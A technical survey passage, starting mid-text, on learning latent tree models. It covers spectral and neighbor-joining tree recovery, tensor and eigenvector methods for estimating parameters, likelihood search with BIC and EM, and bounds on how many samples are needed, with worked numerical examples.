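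In a simulated tree with 512 leaves, four states per variable and 500 samples, the second singular value perfectly separated sibling leaves from all other pairs, while the $Q$ values of neighbor joining overlapped for the two groups. Jaffe and colleagues also compared whole trees by the Robinson–Foulds distance, which counts the splits of the leaves that appear in one tree but not in the other. On caterpillars with 512 leaves, spectral neighbor joining was considerably more accurate than neighbor joining. On balanced trees of the same size, its advantage was smaller but grew as the edges became weaker.

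With 128 leaves, spectral and ordinary neighbor joining both beat recursive grouping on balanced trees. On caterpillar trees with weaker edges, recursive grouping beat ordinary neighbor joining, but spectral neighbor joining beat both. On random trees from a standard model of ancestry, spectral and ordinary neighbor joining were about equally accurate. Within each balanced or caterpillar tree, all edges had the same strength, so these results provide little evidence about trees that mix strong and weak edges. They also average only five runs.

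### Splitting from the top

One can also start with all the leaves and split them. Aizenbud, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Top-Down Recovery of Latent Tree Models*, treat the affinities as the weights of a graph over the leaves. They form its Laplacian, $L=D-R$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $R$. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is zero, and its eigenvector has equal entries. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, minimizes

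$$\sum_{i<j}R_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)^2$$

among vectors of length one whose entries add up to zero. Strongly related leaves therefore get similar values, while the zero sum forces some entries to be positive and others negative. In the running example, the entries for $X_1$ to $X_4$ are 0.42, 0.54, −0.29 and −0.67, so the signs separate the two true pairs.

Aizenbud and colleagues prove that, with exact affinities, the signs always split the leaves along a single edge of the hidden tree, whatever its shape and edge strengths. This is a stronger result than the expected grouping of similar leaves. An older theorem establishes the single-edge split for a graph obtained by eliminating the hidden nodes of a tree, much as an engineer replaces a network of resistors with an equivalent one between its terminals. The new step is to show that the affinity graph always arises in this way from some tree of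 the same shape with different edge weights.

The algorithm splits each half again until the pieces are small enough for another method to handle, and then joins the pieces. To join two, it finds the edge in each piece where the connection attaches, using the leaves of the other piece as an outgroup. The affinities between a piece's leaves and the outgroup indicate how far each leaf is from the connection, and the algorithm chooses the edge that best fits these values.

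Top-down splitting saves a lot of time when the method applied to the pieces is slow. On simulated trees with 2,000 leaves and 8,000 samples, the maximum-likelihood program RAxML took more than five and a half hours by itself. With splitting into pieces of at most 128 leaves, it took about 21 minutes and was similarly accurate. Splitting also made neighbor joining faster and more accurate.

Smaller pieces reduce the running time further, but they give the joining step less information. On a balanced tree with 2,048 leaves, accuracy fell when the pieces were very small. The simulations used a slightly different algorithm from the one in the theorem. It tried a second cut, at the largest gap in the Fiedler vector, and kept whichever cut gave the smaller second singular value.

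Both of these methods assume that every hidden variable has exactly three neighbours, so they can't return a star with four leaves. They still summarize each pair of leaves with one affinity. They use the spectrum to combine evidence across leaves, whereas the quartet test uses it to compare variables with several components.

### Why pairs leave a rotation undetermined

Even when the tree is known exactly, its probabilities must still be estimated. Pairwise distributions can't distinguish the two models of three binary leaves described earlier. The first has hidden states with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and leaf probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second has hidden states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and leaf probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4.

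We can write $w_s$ for the probability of hidden state $s$ and $\mu_s$ for the vector of a leaf's probabilities in that state. Because the leaves are independent given the state, the table for any pair is

$$M_2=\sum_s w_s\,\mu_s\mu_s^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.29&0.21\\0.21&0.29\end{pmatrix}$$

in both models. Whitening means finding a matrix $W$ that turns this table into the identity, $W^\top M_2W=I$. Here one choice is

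$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2.5\\1&-2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends a state with leaf probability $q$ to the point $(1,\;5q-2.5)$. The two states of the first model go to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and those of the second go to $(1,2)$ and $(1,-0.5)$.

In each model the two directions are perpendicular because the vectors $v_s=\sqrt{w_s}\,W^\top\mu_s$ satisfy $\sum_s v_sv_s^\top=I$. Any two perpendicular unit vectors satisfy this equation, so the pairs don't determine which way the vectors point. Rotating both vectors of the first model by 18.4 degrees gives those of the second. Many other rotations also give valid probabilities, and across them the first hidden state's share of the population ranges from 14% to 86%.

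### How triples fix the rotation

The distribution of three leaves is a three-way table, or third-order tensor. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, write it as

$$E[x_1\otimes x_2\otimes x_3]=\sum_s w_s\;\mu_{1s}\otimes\mu_{2s}\otimes\mu_{3s},$$

where $\mu_{1s}$ is the average of the first leaf in state $s$, and $a\otimes b\otimes c$ is the table whose entries are all the products of one entry from each vector. If the leaves have different probabilities, a linear transformation first converts two of them to the scale of the third. It uses the inverse of a pairwise table, so it needs the rank condition.

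Applying $W$ to all three sides of the table gives

$$T=\sum_s \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_s}}\;v_s\otimes v_s\otimes v_s.$$

Whitening also shrinks the tensor when leaves have many states. *Weighted Tensor Decomposition for Learning Latent Variables with Partial Data* (2017) explains that the whitened tensor has only $K\times K\times K$ entries. With 1,000 words and $K=10$ topics, whitening reduces the tensor from a billion entries to a thousand.

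In the two binary models, the whitened tables agree in every entry except the last, which is 0 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. This entry fixes the rotation. To find the directions, one can use power iteration, which multiplies the table by a trial vector on two of its sides, rescales the result to length one and repeats. For the second model, a step before rescaling is

$$(a,b)\;\mapsto\;(a^2+b^2,\;2ab+1.5\,b^2).$$

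Starting from $(0,1)$, the ratio of the second coordinate to the first is 1.5 after one step, 1.96 after two and 2.00 after three, so the direction is $(1,2)$. Solving $5q-2.5=2$ gives $q=0.9$, the leaf probability in that state. Multiplying the table by the unit vector in this direction on all three sides gives $2.236=1/\sqrt{w}$, so the state has probability $w=0.2$. Subtracting this component from the table leaves the component for the other state, which has leaf probability 0.4 and state probability 0.8.

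Each step squares the trial vector's overlap with every component, so one component soon dominates. But in the first model, an iteration started at $(0,1)$ moves to $(1,0)$, exactly halfway between the two components, and stays there. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues therefore restart from random vectors. They also prove that the errors from subtracting one component after another need not accumulate.

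Triples need more data than pairs. If we treat the whitening matrix as exact, 1,000 samples give the last entry of the table a standard error of about 0.5, a third of the difference between the two models. Whitening divides each leaf by its correlation with the hidden variable, which is 0.4 here. Halving those correlations would multiply the error by eight, so the same precision would take 64 times as many samples.

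Triples don't help with Gaussian vectors, whose third moments about the mean are zero. If a hidden node is a vector of several independent Gaussian components, no amount of data can determine the rotation.

### Chang's eigenvectors

Joseph Chang had already shown in 1996 that triples determine the probabilities in an evolutionary tree. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, give a short version of the argument. Take three leaves $a$, $b$ and $c$ around a hidden variable $h$. Let $P_{ab}$ be the table of probabilities of $b$ given $a$, and let $P_{ab}^{\gamma}$ be the table of probabilities, given $a$, that $b$ has a certain value and $c$ is in state $\gamma$. Then

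$$P_{ab}^{\gamma}\,P_{ab}^{-1}=P_{ah}\;D_\gamma\;P_{ah}^{-1},$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_\gamma$ contains the probability of $c=\gamma$ in each hidden state. Everything on the left comes from the leaves. The eigenvalues of that matrix are the entries of $D_\gamma$, and its eigenvectors are the columns of $P_{ah}$, up to scale.

For the second binary model, with $\gamma=1$, the left side is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.94&-0.36\\0.06&0.36\end{pmatrix},$$

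and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.4, the two leaf probabilities. If two hidden states gave $c=\gamma$ the same probability, their eigenvalues would coincide and the rotation would return. Mossel and Roch avoid this by combining all the states of $c$ with random weights, which almost surely makes the eigenvalues different.

The equation also holds when paths of several edges connect $h$ to the leaves. If $h$ has a hidden neighbor $g$ on the side away from $a$, the transition matrix for the edge between $h$ and $g$ is $P_{hg}=P_{ah}^{-1}P_{ag}$. But each decomposition returns the hidden states in an arbitrary order, so "state 1" of $h$ in one triple may be "state 2" in another. Chang assumes that the largest entry in each row of a transition matrix is on its diagonal, which fixes the order. Mossel and Roch drop that assumption. They divide the tree into parts, do all the calculations in each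 part relative to one nearby leaf, and reconnect the parts. Using one leaf for the whole tree would also keep the order consistent, but errors would grow exponentially along the long paths.

### Learning the tree and its parameters together

*Scalable Latent Tree Model and its Application to Health Analytics* (Huang, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) combines these steps in one parallel method. The method computes distances from the top $K$ singular values and takes the same groups from the spanning tree as Chow–Liu grouping does. Separate processors then run recursive grouping on the groups and decompose the tensor of a triple as soon as they find siblings. The method uses the same singular value decompositions for the distances and the whitening.

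The method processes the groups in parallel, so it must merge the results afterwards. Two overlapping groups may find different hidden variables on the path between their central nodes. The method keeps the hidden variable next to each central node, as found by that node's own group, and joins these two variables. The order of the hidden states may also differ across triples, so the method then aligns it by comparing all the triples with a common reference variable.

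The gain depends on the size of the largest group, so it is large for a long chain with similar edges and small for a star. The parameter estimates can also initialize EM.

### Singular transition matrices

All of these parameter methods invert a matrix, so they fail when a transition matrix is singular (has determinant zero). Mossel and Roch give evidence that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Their algorithm learns an accurate model in time polynomial in the number of leaves if all determinants are bounded away from zero and one and no state is too rare. Without the requirement that determinants be bounded away from zero, learning a hidden Markov model is at least as hard as learning parity with noise.

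In the parity problem, each example is a row of random bits followed by a label bit. The label indicates whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, but it is sometimes wrong. The task is to learn to predict the correct parity. A hidden Markov model can generate such examples with four states that track the current bit and the running parity. The next hidden state depends only on the running parity, so the four-row transition matrix has only two distinct rows, which gives it rank two and determinant zero.

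The example also shows why low-order moments fail. If the secret subset has 20 positions, those 20 bits and the final bit make 21, and any 20 of them are independent fair coins. The pattern appears only in the joint distribution of all 21, so pairs and triples are indistinguishable from noise.

The hardness result depends on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn parity with noise. It concerns only the worst case, so many singular models may be easy to learn. The problem does not arise when the hidden variables are binary, because a two-by-two transition matrix with determinant zero makes its two variables independent, and a minimal tree has no edge between independent variables.

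Making the matrices very slightly nonsingular doesn't help either, because the change is detectable only in a large enough sample. Singular matrices also arise without any hidden parity. Mossel and Roch point out that many hidden Markov models in use have different numbers of states at different nodes. A hierarchy of concepts could easily have this property too. If a general topic has two states and each of its subtopics has five, the table between two subtopics has rank at most two, and no single $K$ satisfies the rank condition for the whole tree.

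## Likelihood search and EM

Likelihood search allows each hidden variable in a tree to have a different number of states. It proposes a tree and a number of states for each hidden variable, finds the probabilities that make the data most likely, scores the result, then changes the model slightly and repeats. A general topic can have two states and its subtopics five, if that scores best. Observed variables can also have different numbers of states, so one model can combine yes-or-no symptoms with five-point ratings.

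### Moving from tree to tree

In *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis*, Zhang (2002) developed a likelihood search for an application in traditional Chinese medicine, where model quality mattered more than speed. A hierarchical latent class model is a latent tree in which all variables are discrete and every observed variable is a leaf.

Scoring every such model is impossible. Twenty leaves can form about $2\times10^{20}$ trees in which each hidden variable has three neighbours, even before anyone chooses the numbers of states. Zhang therefore used hill-climbing, which scores all the models one move away from the current one, keeps the best and stops when no move raises the score. The search starts from a star and, in its later versions, has five moves:

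- Add a hidden node between a hidden variable and two of its neighbours.
- Remove a hidden node and attach its neighbours to an adjacent hidden variable.
- Relocate a node from one hidden variable to an adjacent one.
- Add a state to a hidden variable.
- Remove a state.

Zhang proved that the first three moves can turn any tree without redundant nodes into any other. Hill-climbing may still miss the best tree because it never accepts a move that lowers the score.

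In the earlier four-leaf tree, with all variables binary, the search starts with a star, which has one two-state hidden variable above all four leaves and takes 9 parameters. Adding a hidden node above $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives the correct tree, with 11 parameters. Adding a third state to the star's hidden variable instead gives 14 parameters and also improves the fit, since a star with a four-state hidden variable can reproduce the tree's distribution exactly.

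At each step, the search can add a state to a hidden variable or add another hidden variable. According to Mourad and colleagues, a search that starts from a star and takes the largest increase in BIC keeps adding states and never adds a hidden variable. Dividing each increase by the number of parameters added corrects this. If a third state raised BIC by 30 and added 5 parameters, while a new hidden variable raised it by 20 and added 2, the gains per parameter would be 6 and 10, and the search would add the hidden variable.

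Zhang tested the original search on simulated data from a tree with three hidden variables, each with three states. Using BIC, the search recovered the exact tree from 50,000 and 100,000 records, and came within one or two moves of it from 5,000 and 10,000. The numbers of states were harder to learn. Even with 100,000 records, BIC gave one of the hidden variables two states instead of three, while the Akaike criterion, which has a lighter penalty, gave the three variables two, four and four states. All these models predicted new records almost as well as the true model, so the errors could not have been detected from predictive accuracy.

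### When the parameter count is wrong

BIC subtracts $\tfrac12\log N$ for each parameter. When every variable is observed, the score approximates the log of the data's average probability over all parameter values, which justifies the penalty. The score is also consistent, meaning that with enough data the true model outscores every model that is not equivalent to it. Zhang and Kočka (2011), in *Effective Dimensions of Hierarchical Latent Class Models*, explain that the approximation fails when some variables are hidden, and that no one had proved BIC consistent for such models.

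One problem is that some parameters have no separate effect on the data. A model with a binary hidden variable above two binary leaves has five parameters, but the joint distribution of the leaves has only three free values. The effective dimension of a model is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can move the observed distribution. At almost every parameter value, it equals the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the observed probabilities with respect to the parameters.

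Zhang and Kočka give an example in which the usual count reverses the ranking of two models. Both contain the three-state hidden variables $g_1$ and $g_2$, with the same three-state leaves below them. In the simpler model, a two-state hidden variable lies between $g_1$ and $g_2$, while in the other an edge joins them directly.

| Model | Usual count | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state variable between $g_1$ and $g_2$ | 45 | 43 |
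| Direct edge | 44 | 44 |

The difference comes from the joint probability table of $g_1$ and $g_2$. A two-state variable between them limits this three-by-three table to rank two, which leaves seven free values, but the model uses nine parameters to describe them. A direct edge allows any table, with eight free values and eight parameters. The direct-edge model can therefore produce every distribution that the other model can, and more, yet it is the smaller model by the usual parameter count.

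Zhang and Kočka generated 10,000 records from the model with the two-state variable. Two search algorithms using BIC both returned the direct edge. At this sample size, BIC subtracts 4.6 points per parameter. The usual parameter count therefore favours the direct edge by 4.6 points, whereas the effective dimension favours the true model by the same amount. The error removed a hidden variable with fewer states than its neighbours, and a general topic above more detailed subtopics might have this structure.

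Correcting the penalty takes a lot of computation because the Jacobian has a row for almost every combination of observed values, or about a million rows for twenty binary leaves. Zhang and Kočka proved that the calculation splits into a separate one for each star, which makes it feasible for large trees. Researchers have mostly continued to use ordinary BIC because it works reasonably well in experiments. Even a consistent score would not guarantee the right tree, since hill-climbing might never reach it.

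### Faster searches

The search must fit each candidate model separately, usually by EM, so its running time grows quickly. In Zhang's original search, it grows as the fifth power of the number of observed variables. A later algorithm, EAST, first adds nodes and states, then relocates nodes, and finally removes unnecessary parts of the model. It re-estimates only the parameters that each move affects. Mourad and colleagues put its running time at the number of search steps times $p^2N$.

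*Learning Latent Superstructures in Variational Autoencoders for Deep Multidimensional Clustering* (2018) adds two moves to the search, one that combines variables into a single node and one that separates them again, and alternates between searching and training a neural network.

Harmeling and Williams's *Greedy Learning of Binary Latent Trees* replaces the search with a single pass from the leaves upward. Its method, BIN-G, takes the two variables with the highest mutual information, puts a hidden variable above them and uses BIC to choose its number of states. The new variable replaces the pair, and the procedure repeats. If BIC selects a single state, the hidden variable explains nothing, so the procedure stops, possibly leaving several separate trees. With $p$ leaves, the method fits at most $p-1$ hidden variables before a final round of refinement.

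BIN-G took about an hour on 16,242 newsgroup posts and 100 words, while a search program by Zhang had not finished after several days. But in the earlier case with two good and two poor measurements, BIN-G would first join the good ones, $X_1$ and $X_3$, which belong to different hidden variables, and could not separate them later.

The bridged-islands algorithm tests larger groups. It starts with the most dependent pair and adds variables one at a time, as long as one hidden variable can account for all the dependence in the group. In the binary running example, it starts with $X_1$ and $X_2$ and adds $X_3$, since a single hidden variable can explain any three leaves of a binary tree. Given enough data, two hidden variables fit better than one when it adds $X_4$, so it keeps $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the first group and makes $X_3$ and $X_4$ the second. The algorithm then estimates the values of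 the two hidden variables and connects them with a Chow–Liu tree.

Every hidden variable in the result has an observed neighbour, so the effective depth is one. A general topic whose only neighbours are other topics can't appear. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2016) therefore uses these islands only as the first phase of learning deeper topic hierarchies from text.

Mourad and colleagues compared the algorithms, limiting each run to six hours. The table gives running times in seconds and BIC scores on separate test data. Scores closer to zero are better.

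| Data | Observed variables | EAST | BIN-G | Bridged islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tree | 19 | 309 s; −10,092 | 0.3 s; −10,010 | 183 s; −10,073 |
| Alarm (simulated) | 37 | 6,389 s; −12,316 | 100 s; −17,600 | 320 s; −12,296 |
| Newsgroup words | 100 | did not finish | 1,302 s; −120,230 | 6,312 s; −117,278 |

Search usually scored best with ten or fewer variables but became impractical well before a hundred. Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping scored −117,580 on the newsgroup words, close to the score for bridged islands. On the Alarm data, a Chow–Liu tree with no hidden variables scored −11,281, better than any latent tree. The scores also depend on the penalty. Harmeling and Williams found that a star had a higher likelihood on the newsgroup words than either of their tree methods, but the star scored worse in the comparison by Mourad and colleagues, which penalizes parameters.

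### One step of EM

All of these methods require finding the best parameters for a given tree. Estimating each edge's parameters would be easy if the hidden values were observed. EM alternates between inferring the hidden values from the current parameters (the E-step) and re-estimating the parameters from those inferences (the M-step), and neither step lowers the likelihood.

In the Gaussian running example, $h$ and the leaves $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ form a star with edge correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45. The analyst knows the correlations between the leaves, $r_{12}=0.56$, $r_{13}=0.36$ and $r_{23}=0.315$, and starts by guessing 0.5 for every edge.

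For the E-step, Dagan, Daskalakis and Kandiros (2022), in *EM's Convergence in Gaussian Latent Tree Models*, give the expected value of $h$ as a weighted sum of the leaves:

$$E[h\mid x]=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\rho_i/(1-\rho_i^2)}{1+\sum_j\rho_j^2/(1-\rho_j^2)}.$$

With every $\rho_i$ equal to 0.5, each weight is 1/3, so the best guess for $h$ is the average of the three leaves. Given the leaves, $h$ still has a variance of 0.5.

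The M-step treats these inferences as data. The covariance of $X_1$ with $h$ becomes

$$\tfrac13\,(1+r_{12}+r_{13})=\tfrac13\,(1+0.56+0.36)=0.64,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.625 for $X_2$ and 0.558 for $X_3$. The variance of $h$ is the variance of the average, 0.608, plus the remaining 0.5, which makes 1.108. Leaving out the 0.5 would treat the guesses as exact and make the correlations too large. Dividing each covariance by $\sqrt{1.108}$ gives new edge correlations of 0.61, 0.59 and 0.53.

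The third estimate has moved away from its true value of 0.45, because each step improves the overall fit but can make an individual estimate worse. After ten steps, the estimates are 0.77, 0.72 and 0.45, and progress has become slow. With three leaves and exact correlations, the earlier formula $\rho_1^2=r_{12}r_{13}/r_{23}$ gives 0.8 immediately. EM is more useful when there are many leaves and noisy data, because it combines all the evidence. It also works for discrete variables with different numbers of states.

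### Where EM can get stuck

EM stops changing at a stationary point, where the likelihood is flat to first order, but this need not be the best fit. If the analyst had started with zero for every edge, the E-step would have assigned the same value of $h$ to every record, and the M-step would have returned zero again. Correlations of 1, 0.56 and 0.36 are also stationary, because they make $h$ a copy of $X_1$ and the M-step then returns the same correlations. With these values, the model predicts a correlation of 0.20 between $X_2$ and $X_3$ instead of 0.315.

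Dagan and colleagues proved that with one hidden Gaussian variable, positive edge correlations and exact data, these are the only kinds of false stationary point. If every starting correlation is strictly between zero and one, EM avoids them and converges to the true parameters. With a finite sample, the number of records needed for error $\varepsilon$ is at most a polynomial in the number of leaves, divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

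For Gaussian trees with several hidden variables, they proved that every false stationary point has at least one edge with a correlation of zero or one. So if a fit to exact data stops with every correlation strictly between zero and one, it has found the true parameters. They did not prove that EM avoids the false points in these larger trees. Both results assume that the analyst already knows the correct tree.

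The likelihood of a discrete model often has several local maxima, so analysts usually run EM from many random starting points. Mourad and colleagues also describe a method that fits one hidden variable at a time, from the leaves upward, and then uses the result to start EM on the whole tree. In their experiments, this method converged better than ordinary EM but still failed to converge on the largest dataset.

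A small sample can have two different best fits. *Likelihood landscape of binary latent model on a tree* (Clancy, Lyu and Roch, 2025) describes an example by Mike Steel with four binary leaves and two records. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are under the hidden node $h$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ are under the hidden node $g$. In one record, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are $+1$ and the other leaves are $-1$, and in the other record all the signs are reversed. If edge correlations can't be negative, one best fit makes $X_1$ and $X_3$ perfect copies of a shared hidden state and $X_2$ and $X_4$ random noise. The other best fit swaps the roles of the two pairs. Both give each record a probability of 1/8, compared with 1/16 if all the leaves were independent. The example has only two records, so it does not show that such ties persist in large samples.

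### Rare flips and a known tree

Sebastien Roch proved in 2006 that finding the maximum-likelihood evolutionary tree is NP-hard. This result concerns the worst case over all possible datasets, so it is compatible with the success of distance methods, which can find the tree efficiently when the data were generated by a tree and the sample is large enough.

Clancy and colleagues studied when it is easy to fit the edge parameters of a known tree. In their model, every variable is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, every hidden variable has three neighbours, and each edge flips the sign with its own probability. They proved that if the flip probabilities are all small and on a common scale $\delta$, then with unlimited data the log-likelihood is strongly concave in a box around the true parameters. It curves downward in every direction there, so it has a single peak inside the box. The width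 of the box is proportional to $\delta$ and doesn't depend on the shape of the tree or the number of leaves.

This is because rare flips make the hidden states easy to infer from the leaves. Each edge can then be estimated almost separately, and the influence of one edge's estimate on another's falls exponentially with the distance between them. The theorem proves that a small enough $\delta$ exists but does not give its value. An edge correlation of 0.5, like the one between $h$ and $g$ in the running example, corresponds to a flip probability of 25%, so the result may not apply to concepts that are only moderately related.

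With enough data, the finite-sample likelihood has the same shape in the box. An algorithm that adjusts one edge at a time then converges exponentially fast to the best fit in the box if its starting values are close enough to the truth. The square root of their summed squared errors must be at most of order $\delta$. If 100 edges have equal errors, each error can be only a tenth of that limit, so the condition on each edge becomes stricter as the tree grows. A distance method could supply both the tree and the starting values, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will be accurate enough.

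In a simulation, Clancy and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct tree of 20 nodes and 200,000 records. The true flip probabilities were between 2.5% and 5%, and the algorithm started at 10% for every edge. Over 25 runs, the error fell exponentially to about 0.001. The theorem requires the number of records to grow exponentially with the diameter of the tree. For a balanced tree, this number is polynomial in the number of leaves. Clancy and colleagues suspect that it only needs to grow logarithmically with the number of leaves.

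## How many samples are needed

The number of samples needed depends on whether an analyst wants the exact tree or only a tree whose observed distribution is close to the true one. Take a binary version of the running example with the same edge correlations, except that $h$ and $g$ now correlate at 0.99. With margins of three standard errors, the spectral quartet test would need about 1.2 million samples to find that $X_1$ belongs with $X_2$. But a star with the same four leaf edges gives every event a probability within 0.0036 of the tree's. An analyst can therefore use the star for predictions, and needs the million samples only to learn whether there are two concepts or one.

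Even in the easiest cases, recovering the exact tree takes a number of samples that grows with $\log p$, where $p$ is the number of observed variables. Roch and Sly (2015), in *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference*, explain this by counting. There must be at least as many possible datasets as possible trees. $N$ samples of $p$ binary variables can form $2^{pN}$ datasets, while the logarithm of the number of trees grows like $p\log p$. A tree with 20 leaves can take about $2\times10^{20}$ forms, so recovering it requires at least four samples. With 1,000 leaves, it requires at least ten. Whether an algorithm can come close to these minimums depends mainly on how far the hidden variables are from the data.

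### Depth and weak correlations

Correlations multiply along a path, so they shrink geometrically with its length. In a balanced binary tree with 1,024 leaves, two leaves on opposite sides of the root are about 20 edges apart. If every edge correlation is 0.5, the correlation between those leaves is about $10^{-6}$. The standard error of a weak correlation is about $1/\sqrt N$, so it takes around $10^{12}$ samples to distinguish a correlation that small from zero.

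A hidden Markov model with 1,024 observations has a much larger diameter, but it is far easier to learn. Every edge between two hidden states has four leaves around it that are at most five edges apart. The correlations between these leaves are at least 0.03, and about a thousand samples reduce the standard error to that size. An algorithm can reconstruct the chain from tests on these nearby leaves, without comparing leaves at opposite ends.

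This is why effective depth matters more than diameter. If every hidden variable has an observed one within $\delta$ edges, then it also has one within $2\delta+1$ edges in each direction. This is because if you walk $\delta+1$ edges in any direction from a hidden variable, you either meet an observed variable or reach another hidden one. The observed variable nearest to that second hidden variable is at most $\delta$ edges from it, so it can't lie back past your starting point.

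### The logarithmic bound for shallow trees

If the effective depth stays constant as $p$ grows, order $\log p$ samples are enough. The relaxed version of recursive grouping uses only distances below a cut-off, and it returns the right tree if every difference $d_{ik}-d_{jk}$ that it uses is accurate to within some tolerance $\lambda$. For a single triple of variables, the probability of a larger error is at most about $e^{-JN}$, where $J$ depends on the tolerance and the cut-off but not on $p$. There are at most $p^3$ triples, and the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

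$$P(\text{wrong tree})\le p^3e^{-JN}\le\eta\quad\text{if}\quad N\ge\frac{3\log p+\log(1/\eta)}{J}.$$

Going from 100 variables to 10,000 therefore only doubles the first term.

Deeper trees need more samples because $J$ is smaller. For binary symmetric variables, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an estimated correlation is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. An error of $\lambda$ in a distance corresponds to an error of about $\lambda r$ in the correlation $r$, so $J$ is proportional to $\lambda^2r^2$ for the weakest correlation the algorithm uses. That correlation falls exponentially with effective depth. In a balanced tree, depth grows like $\log p$, so the bound on the number of samples becomes a power of $p$.

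Erdos, Steel and colleagues (1997) had found a similar result for evolutionary trees in *A few logs suffice to build (almost) all trees (I)*. They gave upper and lower bounds on the length of DNA sequence needed, along with a polynomial-time algorithm. Their short quartet method tries a range of cut-offs. For each one, it splits a set of four leaves into two pairs only if all the distances between the leaves fall below the cut-off, and then deduces further pairings. For example, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ pair off against $X_3$ and $X_4$, and also against $X_3$ and $X_5$, they must pair off against $X_4$ and $X_5$. The method rejects a cut-off if its pairings conflict, and it succeeds if all the remaining cut-offs give the same tree.

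As Mossel (2003), in *Phase transitions in Phylogeny*, states the bound for binary symmetric trees, the method succeeds if

$$N>\frac{c\,\log p}{(1-\rho_{\max})^2\,\rho_{\min}^{\,d}},$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$ are the weakest and strongest edge correlations, $d$ is proportional to the depth, and $c$ depends on the permitted probability of error. In common models of random trees, the depth is typically only of order $\log\log p$, so a power of $\log p$ is enough for most of them. The balanced tree is the hard case.

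*Optimal Phylogenetic Reconstruction from Sampled Quartets* (2026) proves that a number of randomly chosen quartets proportional to the number of leaves $p$ is enough to find a tree close to the true one in polynomial time, even if some of the pairings are randomly wrong. This saves computation, since 1,000 leaves form 41 billion quartets, but the pairings still have to be estimated from samples. In a balanced tree, most random quartets contain leaves that are far apart, and these quartets take the most data to pair correctly.

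### Methods that use long distances

Neighbor joining has no distance cut-off, and Atteson's condition for its success applies to every pair of leaves, so the number of samples needed to meet that condition grows exponentially with the tree's diameter. For the earlier chain whose end observations correlate at $10^{-24}$, that number would be around $10^{48}$.

That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations of trees with 20 species, *Why neighbor-joining works* found that a weaker set of conditions, which also guarantees the right tree, held for sequences about a tenth as long. But neighbor joining still needs very long sequences for large trees. Roch and Sly cite a proof that the required length is exponential in general, however short the edges are. *Constructing big trees from short sequences* (Erdos, Steel and colleagues, 1997) describes short quartets as the statistically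 more powerful method.

Zhang and Tan compared four algorithms on trees of different shapes. The table gives their upper bounds for nodes that are single Gaussian variables, leaving out constants. $D$ is the diameter, $m$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node, and $r$ is the weakest correlation between any two nodes.

| Tree | Recursive grouping | Chow–Liu grouping | Neighbor joining | Spectral neighbor joining |
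|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov chain | $r^{-2}\,4.5^{D}$ | $r^{-2}\log D$ | $r^{-2}\log D$ | $r^{-O(\log p)}\log D$ |
| Double binary tree | $r^{-2}\,4.5^{D}$ | $r^{-2}\,4.5^{D/2}$ | $r^{-2}D$ | $r^{-O(\log p)}D$ |
| Full tree, three or more children per node | $r^{-2}\,4.5^{D}$ | $r^{-2}D$ | not applicable | not applicable |
| Double star | $r^{-2}\log m$ | $r^{-2}\log m$ | not applicable | not applicable |

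Much of the sample requirement is hidden in the factor $r^{-2}$, because $r$ shrinks exponentially with $D$ in a long chain. The table is also a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. Spectral neighbor joining has a worse bound than neighbor joining but was considerably more accurate on simulated caterpillar trees.

Zhang and Tan also proved a lower bound that applies to every method. Among all trees in which every two nodes have a correlation of at least $r$, some require at least order $r^{-2/3}$ samples. When $r$ falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound rises by a factor of 100, while $r^{-2}$ rises by a factor of a million. For the hardest trees, the number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the largest distance, but the exact rate is unknown.

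### Estimating hidden states from many leaves

A single pair of leaves says little about the top of a balanced tree, but there are many such pairs. Suppose every variable is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each edge flips the sign with probability $q$, so the edge correlation is $\rho=1-2q$. Let $S$ be the sum of all the leaves $L$ levels below a hidden variable in a balanced binary tree. The squared correlation between $S$ and the hidden variable is

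$$\frac{(2\rho^2)^L}{1+\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{L}(2\rho^2)^k}.$$

Each extra level doubles the number of leaves but multiplies the squared correlation of each leaf with the hidden variable by $\rho^2$. If $2\rho^2$ is greater than one, the extra leaves make up for the loss, and the hidden variable's correlation with $S$ never falls below a fixed positive level. If $2\rho^2$ is less than one, that correlation goes to zero as levels are added.

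| Edge correlation | Levels | Correlation with one leaf | Correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.107 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.012 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |

The boundary $2\rho^2=1$ is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which corresponds to an edge correlation of 0.707, or a flip probability of about 0.146. For this binary model, no other method of combining the leaves has a better threshold than a weighted majority.

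Mike Steel conjectured that the same threshold determines how many samples are needed to learn the tree. If every flip probability is below 0.146, order $\log p$ samples should be enough, even for deep trees. Mossel proved this for balanced trees and showed that some trees above the threshold require a number of samples that grows as a power of $p$. In these trees, the leaves contain almost no information about how the top branches are connected. For balanced trees whose edge correlations are all 0.6, the number of samples must grow at least like $p^{0.47}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and at 0.5 it must grow like $p$.

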